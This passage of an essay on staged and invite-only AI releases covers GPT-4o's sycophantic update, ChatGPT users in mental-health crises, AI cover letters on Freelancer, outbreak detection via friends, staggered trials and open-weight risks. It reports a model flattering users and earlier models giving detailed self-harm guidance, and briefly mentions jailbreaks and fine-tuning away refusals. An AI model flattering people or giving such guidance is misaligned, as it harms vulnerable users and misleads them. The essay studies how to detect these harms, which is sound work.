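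Slow benefits can stay hidden too. Armona's *Online Social Network Effects in Labor Markets* uses the same rollout to study earnings, and estimates that an extra year of access to Facebook in college raised average pay by around $970 in 2014. A trial long enough to reveal delayed harms might also reveal reasons to release the system widely.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on a small number of users. Although this was not an invite-only launch and the problem was a fault in the model rather than misuse, the case is useful because the test went well and OpenAI still withdrew the update within days of releasing it.

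OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

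OpenAI also had experienced staff try the model, and some of them said it felt slightly off. Members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it prolonged conversations and praised the user too much, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed this risk but had no test for it in its launch process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI weighed the good scores against a few people's impressions and released the model.

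OpenAI finished rolling out an update to ChatGPT on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained that the chatbot was flattering them absurdly. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

More testers would not have prevented this mistake, because the test measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery. A larger test would have made OpenAI even more confident in the wrong conclusion. A longer test might have helped, since OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI has since promised to let staff's doubts block a launch even when test results look good, and to add an optional "alpha" phase in some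 cases for users who want to give direct feedback.

The wide release exposed the fault quickly, partly because the fault was funny and easy to share. A less obvious problem lasted much longer. In March, before the update, Altman and other executives had received a series of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had. The version OpenAI restored in April was from March, and Altman said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI did not replace that version with a less flattering default model until August.

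### Users in distress

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. OpenAI had investigators looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but at the time it wasn't searching conversations for signs of distress.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how common such signs were. The table applies these estimates to the 800 million people who were then using ChatGPT each week and to a preview with 1,000 users.

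| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Among 800 million | Expected among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.7 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so the rows can't be added together. The figures cover users who seemed to be in trouble, whether or not ChatGPT had harmed them. Some users would have had a crisis anyway, and ChatGPT may have helped some.

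A preview with 1,000 users has about a 50 percent chance of including someone with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. But the developer could learn little from one such person. Suppose 0.05 percent of people would show these signs in any week without the chatbot, and using it raises the share to 0.07 percent. The developer would need about 235,000 people with access and as many without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

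An invite-only release would also need an accurate way to find these cases. OpenAI warns that when cases are this rare, small changes in measurement can alter the results a lot, and that a system sensitive enough to be useful will flag some people wrongly. For example, if a million users included 700 real cases, a classifier that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 other users would find 630 real cases and wrongly flag about 1,000 people.

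OpenAI's analysts took their sample after the less flattering GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, so the estimates don't measure how much the earlier versions contributed. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 percent of people could be prone to delusional thinking.

Some risks also build up within a single conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the situations where the company's safeguards can fall short. A tester who asks each alarming question in a new chat could easily miss these failures.

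Yet hints of this problem had appeared in a much smaller group five years earlier, during the limited release of GPT-3 in 2020. One of OpenAI's API customers was Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends. Many users fell in love with theirs. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's model responded to questions about eating disorders and suicide, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger later said that some harm to users had been foreseen.

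So OpenAI needed an enormous number of users to measure how common these signs were, but not to learn that such harm was possible. Replika's users were seeking companionship from a chatbot, so they revealed far more about this risk than a random sample of the same size would have. OpenAI responded by parting ways with Replika and banning developers from using its models for adult content. But that dealt with only one kind of app, and the same risk came back with ChatGPT.

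A moderately sized study can also help reveal hidden harms if it lasts long enough and asks the right questions. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the problems, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, but it would have been a good reason to watch heavy users closely.

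### When most people have the same tool

Some harms depend more on how concentrated a system's users are than on how many it has. A hundred thousand users scattered around the world won't change how any school teaches, but 800 users in a school of 1,000 probably will.

Hiring is a well-documented example. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs, gave subscribers to its more expensive plans a tool that writes a cover letter for a particular job in one click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) analyses more than five million applications from the months before and after the tool's launch. About 65 percent of eligible workers tried the tool, and they used it for 17 percent of all letters.

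Workers with access became about 5 percent more likely to hear back from an employer, though this result is fragile. But across the whole site, the link between a well-tailored letter and an employer's reply weakened by 52 percent. Employers paid more attention to workers' past ratings instead, which probably makes it harder for newcomers to get started.

A small trial would have missed this change and might well have looked like a success. The data cover about 283,000 bidders, and the average job attracted 51 bids. If Freelancer had given the tool to only 100 bidders, and they had bid as often as everyone else, only about one job in 55 would have received a bid from any of them. Employers would have had no reason to read letters differently, and the 100 would have kept whatever advantage the tool gave them.

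Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the same site and simulated an extreme case in which employers can no longer learn anything about ability from letters. In that simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in the first months, though they don't rule out later effects.

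Many other institutions have relied on writing being hard work. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists 50 examples, including homework, peer review and public comments on proposed regulations. In each case, the effort used to limit how much people submitted or show that they were serious.

When producing something no longer takes effort, the people who have to deal with it can be overwhelmed. In autumn 2026 arXiv, the largest site for sharing research papers before peer review, limited how many papers each person could submit. Gault (2026) reports that submissions had doubled in two years and that moderators were struggling to keep up. If 1,000 invited users had each used a new model to produce one extra mediocre paper, neither the developer nor the moderators would have had much reason to worry.

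Volunteers who maintain the software tool curl had a similar problem with false reports of security flaws. LWN describes how Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, first asked people to say whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning them didn't work either, because they could open new accounts. In January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports, which probably also discouraged some people who would have found real flaws.

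### People outside the product

These reports could have harmed Stenberg even if he had never used a chatbot. The same is true of Bernice King, who objected to Sora users' videos of her father, and of people who chatted with the fake personas on dating apps. Their complaints reach a developer only if they know which company's system was involved and how to contact that company, or if journalists report them.

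The health survey used in the Facebook study covered students whether or not they had joined Facebook, so the study's estimate is an average over both groups. But the survey didn't record who had an account, so the researchers can't say how much of the harm fell on students without one. About 85 percent of students at colleges with access had joined by September 2005. If the whole effect had fallen on the other 15 percent, the effect on them would have been about 0.57 standard deviations, which Braghieri and colleagues consider implausibly large.

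On Freelancer, tailoring a letter became about 36 percent less useful for predicting a reply even when the writer hadn't used the site's tool, compared with 70 percent when the writer had. Some non-users may have used ChatGPT instead, but others presumably wrote careful letters themselves and got less credit from employers than before.

Cui and colleagues could measure this because Freelancer had records of every application, with or without AI, and of how employers responded. The maker of a general chatbot has only its own users' conversations. It can see that a user asked for a cover letter and seemed pleased with it, but not that an employer received 50 equally polished letters and stopped reading them.

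## How would an invite-only release have to be run to give early warning?

A developer that can't watch every user can watch a chosen group, and a well-chosen group can show an outbreak days or weeks before a random one does. Christakis and Fowler (2010), in *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, tracked flu at Harvard College in the autumn of 2009. They followed 319 students chosen at random and 425 others whom those students had named as friends. Flu spread through the friends 13.9 days earlier than through the random group, based on diagnoses at the university's health service.

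That estimate uses data from the whole autumn, which nobody has during an outbreak. So the researchers repeated the analysis for each day, using only the data available by then. The friends were detectably ahead by day 16, which was 46 days before daily cases peaked. The lead depends a lot on how researchers count cases, and was only 3.2 days when they used students' own reports of symptoms instead of diagnoses.

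### Friends as sensors

Named friends tend to catch flu earlier because, by the friendship paradox, they have more contacts on average. If people have μ contacts on average, and σ² is the variance of that number (a measure of how unequal people are), then the average friend has this many contacts:

μ + σ²/μ

For example, if half of an app's users have 2 contacts and half have 10, the mean is 6 and the variance is 16, so friends have about 8.7 contacts on average. If everyone had 6 contacts, friends would have 6 too, and asking for names would achieve nothing. Lee and Jo (2026), in *Friendship paradoxes in networks*, note that the formula strictly applies to picking a random friendship and then a person in it. Picking a random person and then one of their friends gives a slightly different figure, but it is never below the average for all users.

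Garcia-Herranz, Moro and colleagues (2014), in *Using Friends as Sensors to Detect Global-Scale Contagious Outbreaks*, tried the idea on Twitter data from 2009. They compared random samples of 50,000 users with equally large samples of accounts those users followed. On average, the followed accounts used 32 popular hashtags 7.1 days earlier. In a second test with 24 new hashtags, the lead ranged from zero to 20 days. The followed accounts also posted nearly three times as often, so they would have used many hashtags first anyway. When the researchers allowed for this, about 65 percent of the new hashtags still seemed to have spread from person to person.

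More recent evidence is less encouraging. *Friends as Sensors* (Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues, 2026) studied X (formerly Twitter) around the 2024 US election. Links to news sites reached the accounts that random users retweeted a median of 70 minutes before they reached the random users themselves. The retweeted accounts posted about six times as many tweets in that period, which may explain part of the lead. The 70 minutes can't be compared directly with the earlier study's week, because the two studies measured different things. A lead of 70 minutes could help a platform that can delete a post at once, but not a company deciding whether to launch a product next month.

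The lead was also about the same for reliable and unreliable news sites. Watching well-connected people can show that something is spreading, but somebody still has to judge whether it is harmful.

The method doesn't work in some networks. In *Disease Surveillance on Complex Social Networks* (2016), Herrera, Srinivasan and colleagues simulated outbreaks among Venezuelan engineering students, most of whom had similar numbers of contacts. Friends of random students gave no more warning than the random students themselves. Faster-spreading diseases also left less time. Among users of Montreal's public wifi, the best-connected 1 percent gave 35 days' warning when each case infected about three others, but only 18 days when it infected about five. A jailbreak that anyone can copy may spread much faster than either disease.

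The developer of a social app has a map of its network, so it can identify the best-connected accounts. It makes sense to watch both those accounts and a random sample of users. In the slower Montreal outbreak, the peak among the best-connected people was 29 times as high as in the whole population, so a developer that watched only them would get an early but exaggerated picture. Random users gave an accurate picture but almost no early warning.

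Misuse that begins among poorly connected users is harder to catch. A technique for making abusive images may start in a small forum with few links to other users, and well-connected people may hear of it late or never. The invited group can also be poorly connected. *Efficient detection of contagious outbreaks in massive metropolitan encounter networks* (2014) simulated outbreaks among Singapore's bus passengers and found that they reached poorly connected groups later than the general population. Corporate security teams would probably be similarly late to learn what teenagers do with a video app.

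Fraudsters also have good reason to hide their misuse, unlike students with flu. If they each think of the same trick independently, it won't appear earlier among named friends than among other users.

Friends are probably useful for detecting visible habits that people copy, but little else. A developer could draw people at random from its waiting list, ask each to name two or three friends who want to join, and admit some of those friends as a separate group. Christakis and Fowler suggest comparing the two groups over time. A behaviour that rises in both at once probably comes from the news or from people's own ideas, while one that rises first among the friends is probably spreading between people. Sora's invitations also brought in friends, but there was no separate random group to compare them with.

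### Who should get the places

Most places should go to people drawn at random from the waiting list, because only a random sample lets the developer estimate how common a harm is among the people waiting. Governments already allocate much more important things by lottery. In 2008, 89,824 people entered a lottery for the chance to apply for a limited number of places in Oregon's health insurance programme for low-income adults, according to *Heterogeneity within the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*. *Preventing depression in high-income countries* reports that a year later, winners were 10 percent more likely than the comparison group to show no signs of depression on a screening test.

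A lottery draws only from people who signed up, and they are likely to be keener and more technical than later users. The developer can partly correct for this by asking applicants about their age, country and intended use, and selecting extra people from groups that rarely apply. This still leaves out people who would never join a waiting list but will use the product once it is on their phone.

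Some invitations should go to skilled attackers, since a random sample of a few thousand people may not include any. Their results should be analysed separately. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) explains that testers who look for the hardest cases can prove that a weakness exists but can't estimate how the system performs on average. A failure to find weaknesses is reassuring only if the testers were good at looking for them. Anthropic's bug bounty found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, yet Amazon's researchers soon got past some of its safeguards.

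Everyone in the random sample should get the same version as the public, including its safeguards. Partners using Mythos Preview encountered no blocks, so their use could not show whether the blocks in Fable 5 would stop misuse. The attackers can test the model with and without the safeguards, which would also show how much protection the safeguards add.

### Letting people in at different times

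A random sample shows how common a harm is among users, but not whether the product caused it. To find out, the developer needs to compare users with similar people who don't have access, which a waiting list provides. For example, the developer could divide 40,000 applicants at random into four groups and admit one group a month.

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
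| A | Access | Access | Access | Access |
| B | Waiting | Access | Access | Access |
| C | Waiting | Waiting | Access | Access |
| D | Waiting | Waiting | Waiting | Access |

In month 2, the developer can compare A and B with C and D. News stories, holidays and exams affect all four groups alike, and people were assigned to the groups at random, so a clear difference probably comes from the product. Medical researchers call this a stepped wedge trial. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) found only 12 such trials, run or planned, although the design suits any programme that can't reach everyone at once. The Facebook study compared colleges in a similar way, but Facebook had not randomised the order in which colleges got access, which allowed the main objection to the study's result.

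By month 4 nobody is waiting, so the comparison ends. This schedule could reveal a harm that appears within weeks, but detecting one that takes a year to develop would require the last group to wait more than a year.

Technology companies already have most of the systems needed for such a release. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes gradually increasing exposure to new features as a standard part of large companies' testing systems. An AI developer would mainly need to keep its groups separate for longer and measure more than clicks.

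The measurements have to include people who are still waiting, but the developer's own records don't cover them. *Local Housing Choice Voucher Distribution Policies Impact Healthcare Utilization* shows how outside records can solve this problem. Officials in one American city put about 3,000 people who were waiting for help with their rent in random order. Insurance records covered both those who had reached the front and those still waiting, so the researchers could compare the two groups' medical care. An AI developer could send everyone on its list the same survey about sleep, harassment or money lost to fraud, or ask their permission to use outside records.

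Even this would miss people who never applied. Neither Bernice King nor the employers who stopped trusting cover letters were on OpenAI's waiting list. The developer needs a way for victims, teachers, moderators and other outsiders to report harm without an account, which would cost almost nothing compared with a large trial. The reports must also reach somebody who can pause the release, or they may lead to no action, like the post about Sydney on Microsoft's forum.

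### When the people waiting are affected too

If people with access can harm people still waiting for it, comparing the two groups will understate the harm. In the extreme case, users of a video app humiliate people in both groups equally often, so the groups look identical even though both are worse off.

*Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) offers a partial solution. The developer admits a growing random share of people, perhaps 1, 2, 5, 10 and then 20 percent, and at each step measures the average outcome for everyone, including those still waiting. It then fits a curve to these averages and extends it to 100 percent. The developer doesn't need to know who is connected to whom.

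Here is an invented example with fewer steps. Before the release, 10 in every 1,000 people report a humiliating video each month. The figure rises to 10.6 when 10 percent have access and to 11.4 when 20 percent do. The first step added 0.6 and the second 0.8. If each further 10-point step adds 0.2 more than the one before, the rate at full release will be 25 per 1,000. A straight line through the first and last measurements would give only 17.

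The forecast is sensitive to small measurement errors, though. If the last measurement had been 11.3 instead of 11.4, the same method would have predicted 20.5. The method also assumes that only small groups of contacts combine to affect any one person, so it does not generally work for effects that appear suddenly past some threshold. For example, a school may keep setting essays until most of its pupils have a chatbot and then stop, and the data from the first 20 percent would not predict this.

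To see such effects, the developer could admit whole schools or towns in random order. Most of a user's contacts would then have access too, and fewer effects would reach people still waiting for it. But people in one school resemble each other, so the trial would need far more users for the same precision.

### How many people it takes

Suppose 1 percent of people on the waiting list are harassed online in a given month, and access to a new app raises this to 1.5 percent. That is a 50 percent increase, and among 100 million users it would mean 500,000 more victims a month. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

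n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.010 and p₂ is 0.015. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The numerator is about 0.193 and the denominator is 0.000025, so the developer needs about 7,700 people with access and another 7,700 still waiting.

With smaller groups it can detect only much larger increases.

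| People in each group | Smallest rise from 1% that it would probably detect |
|---|---|
| 200 | To about 6% |
| 1,000 | To about 2.7% |
| 7,700 | To 1.5% |
| 50,000 | To about 1.2% |

These figures are optimistic. If only half of the victims report the misuse in the survey, the rates to compare are 0.5 and 0.75 percent, and each group needs about 15,600 people. If users instead join five friends at a time, with the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, the design effect triples the original figure to about 23,000 per group.

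A preview for 20 companies can't come close to 7,700 people, but a consumer product can. OpenAI added up to 1,000 people a week to DALL·E 2 from its waiting list, so it could have admitted that many in about eight weeks. The Sora app had a million downloads in under five days. It had plenty of people for a good trial in its first weeks, but no comparison group.

### Checking repeatedly without false alarms

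A developer would, and should, check the results before a trial ends, but an ordinary statistical test allows for only one look. If a developer tests a harmless product at the 5 percent level ten times, at evenly spaced points as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent. Zhou and colleagues point out that anyone who keeps testing indefinitely is certain to get one eventually.

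They recommend tests that remain valid however often the results are checked, and explain them as a kind of betting. In the simplest version, the developer starts with an imaginary pot of 1 and bets against the claim that the harm affects no more than 1 percent of users. To test for a rate of 1.5 percent, it multiplies the pot by 1.5 for every user who suffers the harm and by about 0.995 for every user who doesn't. If the true rate is 1 percent, the pot doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent.

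So the developer can check every morning and raise the alarm if the pot reaches 20. If the true rate is 1.5 percent, this takes a little under 3,000 users on average. That is fewer than 7,700 because the calculation assumes the normal rate of 1 percent is already known. A developer that has to estimate the normal rate from the people still waiting will need more users.

For rare and very serious harms, such as an attack on a hospital, one confirmed case should be enough to stop admissions, even if no pot has reached 20. Most of the evidence about these harms will have to come from the skilled attackers.

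### Deciding in advance when to stop

The developer should write down what it will do about each result before anyone joins. For a video app, it might promise to double the number of users only after 7,700 people have had access for a month without an alarm for any listed harm. It might pause admissions if an alarm sounds or an outsider reports a serious kind of misuse that is not on the list. It might switch the app off if attackers find an easy way to make sexual images of real people and nobody can block it within a day. The developer should also name the person who makes each decision. The numbers here are only illustrations, but setting limits early makes it harder to explain away a bad result when the launch date is close.

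Current practice is much looser. One developer lists staged release among its safety measures, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores it 25 percent on proving that its measures are sufficient, partly because the company doesn't say in advance why it believes they are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some rules now require companies to justify going ahead with a release, and it treats how different developers could apply comparable standards as an unsolved problem.

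Developers should also publish the results, even when they find no misuse. If they find none in a preview with 1,000 users, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the share of users who misuse the model, assuming perfect detection. Combining three such previews would lower the bound to 0.1 percent, but outsiders can do this only if they know about all three. Outsiders also need misuse counts from after the wide release to see how well the behavior of invited users predicts that of later users.

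### What it would cost

Running the release this way would intrude on people's privacy, because the developer would ask them about harassment and money troubles, store more of their conversations, and collect the names of friends who have not agreed to take part. Garcia-Herranz and colleagues see watching a small sample as an alternative to monitoring everybody. This is partly fair, but the people in the sample give up more privacy. They should be able to refuse without losing their place.

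Delay also deprives people on the waiting list of whatever good the product does. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that researchers who already believe something works can't justify making people wait just to measure its effect. But if the rollout has to be gradual anyway, it says, a staggered trial gives better evidence than most evaluations without random assignment. When a company is short of chips, choosing the order by lottery doesn't lengthen the average wait. When it has enough chips, it needs a real doubt about safety to justify the wait, and competitors may release something similar in the meantime.

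A lottery is arguably fairer than giving places to the company's friends and best customers, but it ignores need. A hospital whose computers are under attack has a better claim to a new security model than a curious student does. The developer could reserve some places for urgent cases and leave those users out of the comparison.

The full design would be excessive for a small update to an existing chatbot, where a complaints channel and a few skilled attackers may be enough. It makes more sense for a new kind of product or a release the developer can't undo.

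### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can partly reverse even a wide release if the model runs on its own servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. The company withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users within days of releasing it. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the model's weights and people were downloading them more than three million times a month.

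If a fault causes 100 harmful incidents a day, the total is 1,000 if the developer withdraws the model after ten days, but 36,500 in the first year if nobody can withdraw it. A developer can't withdraw weights once they are published, so it should want considerably stronger evidence before publishing them than before opening an app to everyone.

A developer that releases a model's weights will learn less after release, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, because it can't see how people use their copies. Users can switch off filters and train the model to stop refusing requests. Casper and colleagues say that even the most resistant models withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training when other researchers attack them. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

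If a developer plans to release a model's weights, a preview with filters on its own servers only shows how people misuse a filtered model, which is not what they will have after the release. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers who let users train a model further during a preview will typically not want to block harmful training data, so that they can observe more realistic misuse. Such a preview is riskier than a filtered one, but the developer can monitor it and shut it down. It probably wouldn't attract the most serious attackers, since they can wait for the weights and work in private.

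Giving the weights to a few selected people is a poor intermediate step, as the leaks of LLaMA and Stable Diffusion showed. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), a technical expert proposes publishing research papers first, then offering the model through an API, and releasing the weights last. The Chinese developer Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3 in 2026. It had vetted security partners test the model first, then offered broader access and an API, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

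*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. If a model turns out to be red after its weights are published, the developer can only rely on hosting sites and defenders to limit the damage.

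The framework sets these boundaries by overall judgement, not by a separate test for each factor. This allows for differences between models, but also makes it easier for a company that wants to publish to rate its model green. Adding fixed limits like those described above would be useful. Tse and colleagues do say that developers should retest whenever the form of release changes, so a good result from the API stage would not be enough to justify publishing the weights.

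Developers may eventually have safer steps between a preview on their own servers and a full release. They could keep some of a model's layers on their servers while users run the rest, or tie the model to particular hardware. Casper and colleagues consider both and find serious obstacles, including slow communication between the two parts and attackers who reconstruct the missing layers. For now, the preview is usually the last stage at which a warning can still prevent the release.
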